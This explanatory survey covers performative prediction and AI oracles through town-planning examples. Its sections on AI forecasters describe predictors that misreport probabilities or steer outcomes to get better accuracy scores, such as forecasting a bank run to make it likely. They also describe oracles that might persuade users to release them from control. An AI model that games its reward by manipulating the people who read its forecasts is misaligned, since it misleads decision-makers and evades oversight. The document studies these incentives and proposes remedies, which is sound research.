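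The method uses algorithms designed to stay calibrated against an opponent who sees each prediction before choosing the outcome. A public that reacts to predictions can't cause larger errors than such an opponent could. One of these algorithms chooses a prediction at which its past errors on similar cases cancel out, so that the next outcome can't reinforce an existing bias. The forecaster runs the algorithm for n rounds, publishing a prediction and observing the outcome each time, and saves the prediction rule from each round. The forecaster predicts each new case with one of the saved rules, picked at random. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

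Perdomo assumes that outcomes stay within fixed limits, that people respond to a given prediction in the same way throughout, and that predictions change outcomes but not the facts used to make the predictions. For instance, a prediction about a pupil can affect whether she graduates, but not her past grades. The forecaster must also be free to publish many predictions and to choose among rules at random.

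Choosing the forecast at random gets around the sudden growth cap only on average. Suppose the planners toss a coin and publish 60,000 if it lands heads and 59,999 if it lands tails. Heads triggers the cap and brings 40,000 households, while tails brings 80,000. The average outcome is 60,000, almost exactly the average forecast, but each forecast is wrong by about 20,000. This may be acceptable to a school district that makes predictions for thousands of pupils, but a council about to build one sewer needs to know whether to build it for 40,000 households or 80,000.

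*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extended the result to cases where the facts behind the predictions also change. It concerns "no-regret" algorithms, whose average loss over time comes close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Farina and Perdomo proved that if a developer chooses at random among the successive models of such an algorithm, the mixture is stable however people respond. Stable here means that no single model would have done noticeably better on the data that the mixture produces.

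Finding one stable model is much harder. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proved that once ρ is even slightly above 1, the problem can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient method is known. This holds even when the loss is a squared error and the data respond linearly.

The difficulty comes from models with many parameters. Planners forecasting a single number could halve the range containing a correct forecast each time they publish, as long as the response is continuous. If they publish 50,000 and more than 50,000 households come, a correct forecast lies above 50,000, so they try 75,000 next. Without noise, seven forecasts would narrow the range from 100,000 households to under 1,000. This would work even in the town with the gradual growth cap, where publishing the latest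 count does not.

Finding a stable mixture can still require a developer to release many models. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give the example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method needs roughly d × log(1/ε) releases, where d is the number of parameters and ε is now the largest departure from perfect stability that the developer will accept. Making the result ten times more precise therefore adds a fixed number of releases, whereas with the earlier method it multiplied them. They also proved that, when high precision is required, no method can do much better in the worst case.

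If ρ is at most 1, the developer can average the parameters of the models in this mixture to get one stable model, instead of choosing one at random. But the method requires a convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl, which large neural networks generally don't have. With millions of parameters, the number of releases the guarantee requires would also be far too large to be useful. Even a dozen would be difficult for a planning agency that publishes a forecast every four years.

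All these methods find predictions that match the outcomes they produce, but such predictions can still be very poor. Perdomo gives an example in which an event becomes 1 percentage point more likely than predicted if the published chance is 50% or less, and 1 point less likely if it is higher. No single forecast is exactly right, but a forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, because the event happens about half the time. The average squared error is then about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Publishing either 0% or 100% would reduce it to 0.01, even though the event almost never happens after a forecast of 0% and almost always happens after a forecast of 100%.

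## Would an AI rewarded for accuracy learn to steer?

The planners who kept publishing the latest count had no preferred size for the town, but an AI predictor could come to behave as if it did. This could happen if its developers rewarded it for how accurate each forecast proved after people had read and acted on it. Such a reward favours forecasts that lead to predictable outcomes, even if those forecasts differ from the predictor's best estimate. Whether a predictor would learn to exploit this depends on how its developers train it.

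Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined oracle AI in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) because making a superintelligent system safe in general had proved harder than expected. They found considerable difficulties even with a system that only answers questions. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) traces the more specific concern that an oracle's predictions might change their own outcomes to a 2017 paper by Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke. Armstrong's *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019) extends that concern to a simpler machine that has no reward function and only predicts the next item in a series. If people see its predictions, it too will tend towards self-confirming ones.

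In Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", also from 2019, the characters argue about what a new prediction machine will do. An intern points out that several predictions might each come true because the machine made them, so it will have to choose among them. A mathematician replies that the machine only adjusts its outputs to look more like past observations, and may never settle on a self-fulfilling prediction. An economist compares it to a prediction market, where traders can profit by causing events that nobody else expects. Each character describes something that happens under some method of training or scoring, though Demski did not mean any of them to be entirely right.

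### The reward for predictability

Suppose the council asks for the probability that a factory will open in the town. Developers could mark the answer with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the published probability and what happened, counted as 1 if the factory opens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the predictor publishes p and the real chance is q, the expected loss is

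q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right measures how far the report p is from the true probability q, and the second measures how uncertain the event is. If publishing p has no effect on q, the predictor can reduce only the first term, so it gets the best expected score by honestly reporting q. Scoring rules with this property, such as the Brier score, are called proper.

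If the report does affect the outcome, the predictor can also reduce the second term. At a self-consistent answer, p equals q, so the expected loss is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.09 for a forecast of 0.9, so if both would be self-fulfilling, the predictor scores better by publishing 0.9. A self-fulfilling forecast of 0.1 would score just as well, because the loss depends on how certain the outcome is, not on whether the town needs a factory.

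Both of those answers are honest, but a predictor can sometimes do better still with a dishonest one. Take the town that settles at 50,000, where the average outcome in thousands of households is 20 + 0.6 × forecast. Suppose that higher forecasts also make the outcome less certain, because large estates depend on a few developers who may go bankrupt. Let the variance of the outcome be 4 × forecast. The expected squared error of a forecast f is then

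(20 + 0.6f − f)² + 4f = 0.16f² − 12f + 400

which is lowest when f is 37.5.

| Published forecast (thousands) | Average outcome (thousands) | Squared gap between forecast and average | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 38 | 64 | 120 | 184 |
| 37.5 | 42.5 | 25 | 150 | 175 |
| 42.5 | 45.5 | 9 | 170 | 179 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

A predictor that modeled the town accurately and chose its forecast to get the best expected score would publish 37,500 while expecting 42,500. The forecast would be 5,000 too low, and the town would end up with 7,500 fewer households than under the honest forecast of 50,000, even though nobody designed the score to keep the town small. If higher forecasts made the outcome more certain, with a variance of 400 − 4f, the best-scoring forecast would be 62,500 and the town would grow to 57,500.

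Rewarding a predictor for its own accuracy favours predictable outcomes, but rewarding it for improving on others' forecasts favours outcomes that they failed to foresee. In some prediction markets, a trader who moves the published probability earns the improvement in its logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A trader who secretly makes sure that the factory opens, and moves the market's probability to 100%, gains 2.3 if the market stood at 10% but only 0.1 if it stood at 90%. Demski's economist had this sort of reward in mind.

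### Would a better scoring rule help?

In the last section's example of the roadside plots, the best-scoring forecast differed from the self-consistent one, but the example covered only squared error. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked whether some other proper rule would keep the predictor honest. In their model, an expert (a person or an AI) knows how each possible report would change the probabilities, but the designer of the scoring rule does not. They count a report as honest if it matches what the expert believes after making it, so an honest report is self-consistent.

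They proved that every strictly proper scoring rule can score a dishonest forecast above an honest one. For any such rule and any self-consistent forecast that gives every outcome some chance, the world could respond in a way that makes that forecast the only honest one but lets another score better. This can happen even if the world dampens the forecast's influence, so that a 10-point change in the forecast changes the real probability by less than 10 points.

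If the response to forecasts is a smooth function drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it rules out some outcome completely. Under the Brier score, for example, the penalty for exaggerating an honest forecast grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the benefit of a more certain outcome grows in direct proportion to it. A small enough exaggeration therefore improves the expected score, except when the forecast has no influence at that point or is exactly 50%, where a small change makes the outcome hardly any more certain.

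Suppose the self-consistent chance of the factory opening is 70%, and every 10 points added to the forecast add 2.5 points to the real chance. The best-scoring forecast is then 80%, even though it raises the real chance to only 72.5%. It lowers the expected Brier loss from 0.210 to 0.205, so the predictor overstates the chance to the council by 7.5 points for a very small improvement in score. If the self-consistent chance were 83.3%, the best-scoring forecast would be 100%, although the real chance would be 87.5%.

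Oesterheld and colleagues also proved limits on how dishonest the best-scoring report can be. Let G(p) be the score that an honest expert would expect when the chance is p. For a yes-or-no question, the limit is

gap between report and real chance ≤ L × |G′(p)| / G″(p)

L is the most the real chance can move when the forecast moves by one point. For the factory, L is 0.25. The slope of G, G′, measures how much the expert gains when the event becomes more likely, and the curvature, G″, measures how heavily the rule penalizes misreporting. Under the Brier score, the limit is L times the report's distance from 50%. For the forecast of 80%, this is 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 points, which equals the gap in the example.

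To shrink the gap, a designer needs a rule whose curvature is large relative to its slope. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential function, such as G(p) = e^(Kp), which limits the gap to L/K. If the designer knows a limit on the forecast's influence, they can make the error on a yes-or-no question as small as they like by choosing a large enough K.

The drawback is that the penalties for misreporting become extremely uneven. To keep the factory forecast within 1 point of the truth, K has to be 25. The rule then penalizes a misreport of a given size about 70 times as heavily when the real chance is 67% as when it is 50%, and about 22,000 times as heavily when it is 90%. An AI trained under such a rule might therefore learn very little about events with chances near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule that achieves this accuracy has the same defect, and that the unevenness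 grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

Much of the steering also remains under the exponential rule. If several answers are self-consistent, the rule rewards the expert for choosing the one that makes the event most likely, or least likely if the designer reverses the rule. The expert reports that answer almost honestly, but still chooses it for its effect on the event. For questions with three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the designer knows only a limit on the forecast's influence. A council that asked whether the town would grow, shrink or stay the same would have to accept some dishonesty, in proportion to the forecast's influence when that influence is weak.

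Their most worrying example resembles Merton's bank. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. In the formula Oesterheld and colleagues chose for the readers' response, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier loss of 0.09. But the best-scoring forecast is 100%, which makes a run 94.6% likely and has a loss of 0.054. The lowest loss for a reassuring forecast is about 0.078. Rewarding the AI purely for accuracy would therefore give it an incentive to publish a forecast that makes a run very likely.

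To see how large the errors might be, they ran simulations with the Brier score, assuming that the real chance of an event shifts in proportion to shifts in the forecast. On yes-or-no questions, the largest errors were as large as the theory allows as long as a 10-point change in the forecast moved the real chance by no more than 5 points. Above that, the errors shrank because the real chance followed the forecast so closely that almost any forecast was nearly accurate.

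They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, choosing at random how the outcome probabilities responded to the forecast. Of 1,000 runs, 948 finished. They measured the error by squaring the gap for each outcome, adding the squares and taking the square root. The error averaged 0.10, roughly what results from overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. In the middle half of the runs, it was between 0.04 and 0.14. It depended less on how strongly the forecast influenced the outcome than on where the self-consistent forecast lay. Real forecasts don't influence the world at random, and many hardly influence it at all, so these figures show how much error dishonesty could cause in a world that responds strongly, but they don't estimate the error for actual questions.

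### Auditing the forecaster

A council could also audit its forecasters' working and fine them for misreporting. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds such audits to the model, assuming that an expert is more likely to fail the further the report is from the true probability, and that the penalty for failing is fixed.

In Chan's first version of the model, the chance of an event drifts towards the forecast, as it does for the factory. If p is the original chance, α is the strength of the drift and k is the strictness of the audit, the best report under the Brier score is

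p + α(2p − 1) / (k + 2 − 4α)

For the factory, p is 0.7 and α is 0.25. Without audits, the best report is 80%, as before. It falls to 75% when k is 1 and to 71% when k is 9, but no finite penalty brings it to 70%. Chan proved that the same is true of every strictly proper scoring rule, unless the event is certain, impossible or exactly 50% likely, again because the expected penalty for a tiny exaggeration is smaller than the benefit.

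Chan's solution is to stop rewarding accuracy. If the expert receives a flat fee, the report affects the expert's payoff only through the audit, and the expert does best by reporting the true chance. This is close to paying planners a salary and disciplining those who falsify their figures. The scheme works in the model because the auditors can tell how far each report is from the truth. Real auditors would need an independent estimate of the probability, and an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as an accurate one. Chan also saw no clear way to penalize an algorithm through an audit.

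Auditors would also need to decide which probability is the true one. In Chan's second version of the model, confident forecasts make an event less certain, as when supporters stay home because their candidate seems sure to win. If the candidate originally has a 90% chance of winning, publishing that figure lowers the chance to 64%. Chan counts 90% as the honest report because it was true before publication, but Oesterheld and colleagues would count it as dishonest if the expert knew publication would have this effect. An auditor applying Chan's standard would therefore punish a self-consistent forecast, meaning one that is still accurate after it is published. Chan acknowledges that what counts as manipulation is unclear.

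### When training supplies the incentive

These results concern the report that scores best. Training may never lead a predictor to that report, and some kinds of training create no incentive to find it.

Training a model on a fixed dataset does not reward it for influencing outcomes. A language model first learns by predicting text that people have already written. The usual measure of its error is the negative of the logarithmic score, which Oesterheld and colleagues note is a proper scoring rule. Its predictions during this training cannot change the text, so it can improve only by predicting better. The same applies to a model fitted to past censuses.

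Developers can keep fitting the model this way after people start acting on its forecasts, by retraining it on each new set of outcomes. In the linear town, the forecast settles at 50,000, even though a lower one would score better. Oesterheld and colleagues note that when several forecasts are self-consistent, the result depends on accidents such as the starting point. The forecasts influence the town, but nobody has selected them for the town they produce. This largely supports the view of Demski's mathematician.

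In reinforcement learning on realised outcomes, by contrast, developers publish a forecast, wait for the outcome, and adjust the model to make highly rewarded forecasts more likely. Forecasts slightly below 50,000 would score better on average, partly because they make the town more predictable. Near 50,000, lowering the forecast by 1,000 households reduces the expected squared error by about 4. Given enough rounds, training would push the forecast down to 37,500.

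An AI would need a great many rounds to learn to steer by trial and error, because squared errors vary widely from one outcome to the next. With normally distributed noise, developers would need about 900 outcomes under each forecast to distinguish an average squared error of 175 from one of 200 with reasonable confidence. A planning forecaster that has to wait twenty years for each census could not learn this way. A system that predicts which article a reader will click on could collect that many outcomes in minutes, so learning to steer by trial and error is much more plausible for quick, frequent predictions than for forecasts of a town's population.

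A reward for accuracy can encourage a forecaster to influence outcomes only if someone could act on its predictions before the outcomes were recorded. Developers can remove this incentive, even with reinforcement learning, by training the forecaster on questions that were settled last year and hiding the answers from it, since its predictions cannot affect those answers.

Developers can also favour influence when they select among finished models by their accuracy in use. Suppose a company fits ten models to old censuses and tries each in a different town that responds in the same way. The models will differ by chance, and those that forecast a little too low will tend to have smaller errors. If the company keeps the best performers, copies them with small changes and repeats the process, its forecasts will drift down towards 37,500. The company will have selected its models for their effects,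 even though no individual model has learned to steer. This drift occurs only if each model's forecast affects its own score. If all ten forecast the same town and the council read only one of them, any increase in predictability would help all ten, not just the model that caused it.

Hudson lists four ways a model could come to exploit its influence without anyone deliberately training it to. One is selection, and another is training by some future method that doesn't use gradient descent. The other two could apply even to a model trained only on historical data. It might learn to search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score, or it might generalize from that data in an unintended way once people started acting on its answers.

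On historical data, a model that reports what it expects and a model that chooses the answer that will score best always give the same forecast, because the answer can't change what happened. Developers therefore can't tell from a good training record which of the two a model has learned to do. The difference appears only after people begin to use the forecasts, and only if the model has learned that they do. A model with detailed knowledge of councils might be able to work out how a council will respond to a forecast, which a simple model that extends a trend can't do.

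Hudson mentions the worst case, that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one". The scoring incentive does favor that outcome, since it rewards only low error. But for a predictor to act on this incentive, there would have to be an answer that leads people to disaster when they act on it, the predictor would have to know enough to find it, and its developers would have to let it choose answers by their expected score. The calculations for the factory and the town don't establish any of these conditions. They show only that a score for accuracy would not discourage such an answer.

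### Experiments on small learners

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether changing a predictor's training method could make it start to exploit its influence. They called an incentive "hidden" if a learner behaves as though it weren't there.

In Krueger and colleagues' simplest test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero. Its best prediction in any single round is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round, and therefore perfectly predictable. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round, but removes the first number's variance from the error in the next. If that variance is more than 0.25, a learner that predicts slightly above 0.5 every time will have a lower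 average error over many rounds. The researchers counted this as a failure because they wanted the learner to predict the numbers without influencing them.

Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent passed the test, because this method adjusts predictions to reduce the current error and ignores their effect on the next round. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best-performing fifth. They judged each learner by its error in the last round before replacement, which is low if the learner exaggerated in the round before. Learners trained this way could fail at high rates, even though the measure of error was the same.

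The second test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own past choice. Defecting always earns more in the current round, but cooperating improves the next one. The researchers set the learners' objective to count only the current round's reward, so they should always have defected. Some learned to cooperate instead, which happened with population-based training and sometimes with Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. An objective that counts only immediate reward therefore does not guarantee that training will produce a system that ignores later rewards.

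Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service, designed so that its article recommendations tended to change readers' interests and drive some readers away. Recommenders selected by population-based training changed readers' interests sooner, faster and further. They also changed the readership more than other recommenders that performed equally well. The simulation shows that selection can increase these changes without anyone asking for it. It can't show how much real recommendations change people, because the researchers assumed that they do.

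As a remedy, the researchers moved each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that any benefit from its influence went to another learner. This worked in the two simple tests, but not in the news service. It would not have helped with the factory either, because the forecast changes the outcome it is scored on before anyone can move the predictor.

These learners were far simpler than a language model and found the incentive through trial and selection. A language model might find it by reasoning about its readers, or it might keep reporting what it expects, as most of its training encouraged it to do. The mathematics proves that the incentive exists, but only tests on language models can show how they respond to it.

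In one such test, researchers could describe the linear town to a model, promise it a score based on squared error, and ask for a forecast. They would then repeat the question with the same average response but a variance that no longer depends on the forecast. An honest predictor would answer 50,000 both times, while one that chose its answers to get the best expected score would answer 37,500 the first time and 50,000 the second.

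## Can a question be put so that the answer does not affect its own truth?

Developers can also change the question instead of the training. When a council asks how many households the town will have in twenty years, the number depends on the reply. The council could instead ask the counterfactual question of how many households there would be if nobody ever read the reply. Or it could ask for two conditional forecasts, one with the trunk road and one without it. The counterfactual question protects better against steering, but the conditional forecasts are more useful to a council deciding whether to build the road.

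### If nobody read the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed an oracle that earns a reward only when nobody has read its answer. They assumed, pessimistically, that the oracle is far more intelligent than its users and that at least one of its possible answers would lead the users to release it from their control. Usually the owners give the oracle a reward of zero, switch it off, and only then read its answer. Occasionally, at random, an automatic system hides the answer from everybody, waits for the outcome, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.

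Write F for the number in question, o for the oracle's answer, E for an erasure and S for a proper scoring rule. The oracle's expected reward is

P(E) × (average of S(F, o) when E happens)

After an erasure nobody has read the answer o, so F can't depend on it. The oracle therefore does best by reporting the average value of F in the cases where nobody reads the answer. A predictor scored on published forecasts could improve its Brier score by making the factory's opening more certain, but this oracle can't, because its answers never affect the outcomes it is scored on. An answer that persuaded people to release the oracle would get no reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) expresses the argument as a diagram in which the actual world, where people read the answer, has no effect on the reward.

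The published answers still influence people. Suppose the road-building council would not build the road without a forecast. The oracle then answers 40,000 households, the council reads this and doesn't build, and 40,000 come. If the council would have built the road without a forecast, the oracle answers 80,000, and that comes true. The council's habits determine which outcome occurs, and the oracle has no incentive to favor either.

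Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If investors and customers saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the correct counterfactual answer was 6, but publishing it raised the profit to 7.8. The only forecast for that company that would have come true if published was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, because publication pushed profits 30% above the forecasts.

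The owners must be able to score the answer without having read it. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to give the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the owners also must not put the same question to a second oracle after the first answer is erased, though a council that had lost its sewer forecast would naturally want another. If they did, the first oracle would be rewarded for predicting what happens in a town that had read the second oracle's answer. Neighbouring councils could cause the same problem by using separate oracles and hiding their answers at different times. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* likewise argues that the safety of these designs depends on how several oracles interact, as well as on the exact counterfactual and how the model represents it.

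Each time a planning forecast was erased, a town would also have to run for twenty years without one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes erasing the forecast only in the imagined world that the system uses to choose its answer. This avoids hiding real forecasts, but the answer is never checked against a town that actually went without one.

### Does the answer describe the wrong world?

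Heitzig objects that the premise of a counterfactual question is false from the moment someone asks it, because people who ask an oracle a question intend to read the answer. If beliefs affect the outcome, he argues, the answer "describes the wrong world". Suppose the number of households in the town, in thousands, is 20 + 0.6 × forecast, but would be 38 without a published forecast. The oracle answers 38, the council publishes this, and the town reaches 42.8. A sewer built for 38,000 households would be too small, even though the oracle answered its question correctly.

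Heitzig would rather ask what will happen once people have read the answer and, if several numbers would come true, have the oracle report them as a set. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) also want a predictor that forecasts the effects of its own answers, but they want its training never to reward it for those effects.

The objection is right about the sewer, but sometimes the reader needs to know what would happen without the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, which came out before Heitzig's paper, observes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that defeat themselves. In the town with the growth cap, the oracle would answer 80,000, because nobody would be alarmed without a forecast. The council reads this and caps growth, and the town stops at 40,000. The answer was 40,000 too high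 as a forecast of the actual town, but it was exactly right as a warning, since it gave the size the town would have reached if nobody had been warned.

Heitzig's own method also uses this number. If people's responses meet a few conditions, the oracle reports an interval with the no-answer outcome at one end and a self-consistent forecast at the other. For the linear town, the interval would run from 38 to 50.

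A counterfactual answer describes only what would happen under a council's existing habits. It does not compare the options, so a council choosing between two roads needs a different kind of answer.

### One forecast for each option

The road-building council could instead ask how many households the town will have if the road is built and how many if it isn't. The answers are 80,000 and 40,000, and publishing them changes neither. A forecast affects this town's growth only through the decision about the road, and each question already specifies that decision. Whoever answered the original question could choose between two right answers, and so chose the town's size. Each conditional question has only one right answer, so the council decides whether to build the road.

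The growth-cap town had no correct forecast at all. It has two correct conditional ones, 40,000 households with a cap and 80,000 without.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, worked out when this method succeeds. They call a target forecast-invariant if, once we know the decision, the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome. With Y for the outcome, A for the decision and F for the forecast, the condition is

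P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

where do(F) means that somebody issues the forecast F. Their example is an epidemic. Policymakers order social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always works. Any forecast above 50% then leads to few infections and any lower one leads to many, so every forecast is wrong. The correct conditional forecasts are a 100% chance of many infections without distancing and 0% with it. Policymakers who read these and want few infections will order distancing, which doesn't falsify either forecast.

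Boeken and colleagues also proved that an analyst who knows only which things affect which can be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists if and only if the decision blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome. If a route stays open, at least one possible world with the same pattern of causes has no correct conditional forecast. Other worlds with that pattern may still have one, just as a forecast of 50,000 comes true in the linear town.

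Forecast invariance also helps with training, because the target no longer moves when the forecast changes and developers don't have to keep retraining the model to match it. Boeken and colleagues showed that a model fitted to such a target by a suitable method is both stable and optimal, as Perdomo and colleagues define those terms.

### Influence that bypasses the decision

A forecast made on the condition that the road is built can't affect whether the road is built, but land speculators can still react to it once the council publishes it. If the forecast is 70,000 households or more, speculators buy the fields beside the route and hold out for high prices, so only 60,000 households come. If the forecast is lower, they stay away and 80,000 come. No figure the council could publish would be correct.

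With a milder reaction, a correct forecast exists, but the choice of forecast still affects the outcome. If the outcome with the road were 60 + 0.25 × forecast, in thousands, a forecast of 80 would come true, while a forecast of 60 would lead to 75. A predictor could gain by shifting its answer towards the outcomes that were easiest to predict.

The council could add land prices to the condition and ask for the number of households at each price. But it would need many more forecasts, and it doesn't set the price of land. Loosely described options cause a similar problem. Hudson describes a professor who asks for predictions about several restaurants without saying what meal to order at each. A prediction that the professor won't enjoy the food at one of them might lead the professor to order something cheap there. "Build the road" likewise leaves open how many junctions the road will have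 and whether a sewer will follow.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead if something else affects both the decision and the outcome. Suppose a town has 40,000 households, a new factory would bring 20,000 more, and a new road would bring another 20,000. If councils build roads only where a factory is coming, a forecast of 80,000 households with a road and 40,000 without one will be accurate. But a council that built the road without a factory, hoping to double its town, would get 60,000. It needs a forecast of the road's own effect, and a record of which towns have roads isn't enough by itself to provide one. Boeken and colleagues' condition excludes this case because the factory links the decision to the outcome by another route.

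### The road nobody builds

Even if a forecast doesn't affect the quantity it predicts, a predictor can influence which forecast gets tested. The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm pointed this out in 2010, and the numbers here come from Boeken and colleagues' version of their example. A council wants a factory and can afford one road, to the north or to the south. The chance that a factory opens is 50% with the northern road and 25% with the southern one. The council builds whichever road has the higher forecast and scores the predictor only on its forecast for that road.

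| Forecast for the north | Forecast for the south | Road the council builds | Real chance of a factory | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | North | 50% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 25% | South | 25% | 0.19 |

The predictor improves its score by understating the northern road's chance of attracting a factory, which halves the council's chance of getting one. The forecast for the south is perfectly accurate. The forecast for the north is 30 points too low, but the council never builds that road, so the error never appears in the predictor's record.

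The forecast for the chosen road can also be wrong. Suppose the council prefers the south because the land is cheaper, but will build there only if the forecast chance of a factory is at least 15%. The real chance there is 10%, compared with 50% in the north. If the predictor honestly reports 10%, the council builds in the north and the expected loss is 0.25. If it reports 15% for the south, the council builds there and the expected loss is about 0.09, including the penalty for overstating the chance.

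Councils decide in different ways, and a scoring rule that keeps a predictor honest with one council may fail with another. Boeken and colleagues proved that no ordinary scoring rule that rewards accuracy at all can keep a predictor honest for every way of deciding, even if the predictor has to be honest only about the option the council takes.

### Giving every option a chance

A decision market lets traders forecast what would happen under each of several actions, to help someone choose between them. The economist Robin Hanson proposed such markets in 1999 and suggested cancelling the bets on actions that nobody takes. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how cancelling these bets can reward a false forecast.

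In their example, a company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last trader to make a forecast agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one-third. If the trader reports this honestly, the company invests in wind, and the trader earns nothing because the market's wind forecast hasn't changed. If the trader reports the same chance for solar but falsely says that wind has none, the company invests in solar, and the trader earns an expected 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. The trader gains by steering the company to the option the market was most wrong about, unlike the predictor of the two roads, who gained by steering the council to the most certain outcome.

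Honesty about every action is the best policy in such a market only if every action has some chance of being taken. Chen and colleagues prove this by imagining two traders who disagree only about an action that nobody will ever take. The outcome of that action can never affect their scores, so the same report is best for both. That report can't match both traders' beliefs, so the scoring can't reward both of them for reporting honestly.

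If every action has some chance of being chosen, the organiser can divide the score for the chosen action by the probability of choosing it. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the others. But if the assistant might mark any question, and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked, students have a reason to work on all of them.

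Suppose the council builds the road with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other road 5% of the time. If the predictor's loss on the built road is divided by the probability of building that road, its expected loss is the sum of its expected losses on both roads, whichever has the better forecast. Honest forecasts give 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44. Reporting 20% for the north raises the loss there to 0.34 and the total to 0.53, so the predictor can no longer reduce its loss by understating the northern road's chances.

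The council must then build the worse road one time in twenty. It can make that chance as small as it likes, but not zero, and if the chance were one in a thousand, it would have to multiply the score by a thousand whenever it built that road. Hudson notes that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data, and that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. A school district might choose among reading programmes at random, but few councils would build a trunk road in the wrong place to get honest forecasts.

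### Rewarding results or removing the luck

A council that won't randomise could reward the predictor for good results. If it gives 1 point when a factory opens, the predictor does best by getting the northern road built. Boeken and colleagues show how to add a bonus for accuracy on the chosen road. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference between the two roads' expected results, or the predictor could again do better by getting the southern road built. With a bonus of up to 0.2 points, honest forecasts score an expected 0.65 points and the false ones about 0.41.

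The bonus gives the predictor a stake in what happens, which designers of oracles usually want to avoid. Hudson adds that people would have to specify how much they value every outcome, and that the outcomes may change what they want or whether they can report it honestly. A council that cares about farmland and rents as well as the factory would find setting those values hard. The bonus also gives the predictor no positive reason to be accurate about the road the council rejects.

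Boeken and colleagues' other remedy is to remove the reward for predictability. A predictor's expected Brier loss is its own error plus the uncertainty of the event, so if the council sees enough outcomes, it can estimate the uncertainty and subtract it. On the two roads, the honest and false forecasts would then have the same expected loss of zero, because both are accurate about the road that gets built. The predictor would therefore neither gain nor lose by understating the northern road. The calculation needs at least two comparable outcomes for each option the council takes, but the town builds only one road and has only one census.

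### Two predictors scored against each other

Hudson removes the incentive by having two or more predictors compete. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy on the chosen option minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. With two predictors, A and B, and the Brier score, A's expected score is

(p_B − q)² − (p_A − q)²

where p_A and p_B are their forecasts for the chosen road and q is the real chance of a factory. The term q(1 − q), which made an uncertain event costly to predict, has cancelled out. An easier road improves both predictors' accuracy by the same amount, so neither gains by getting it built.

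The council also needs a suitable way of deciding. In one of Hudson's versions, it believes the more favourable forecast for each road and builds the road that then looks best. Suppose B reports 20% for the north while A honestly reports 50%. The council believes A and builds in the north, and B scores -0.09. If both report 20%, the council builds in the south and both score zero, but A could then gain 0.09 by reporting the true 50% for the north. If B reports 60% for the south to get that road built, the council builds it and B loses about 0.12 to an honest rival. The only stable outcome is that both predictors report honestly on the north and the council builds there.

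Hudson proved that zero-sum scoring works with two or more predictors. Hudson also proved that a rule that treats all outcomes alike must be zero-sum if it is to get the decision-maker's favourite option chosen, with honest forecasts for that option. The theorem does not apply to rewarding factories, but only because that rule favours one outcome. With zero-sum scoring, a council could also search through very detailed plans by repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining plans with the other. About ten comparisons would be enough for a thousand plans, which makes it easier to avoid loosely described options.

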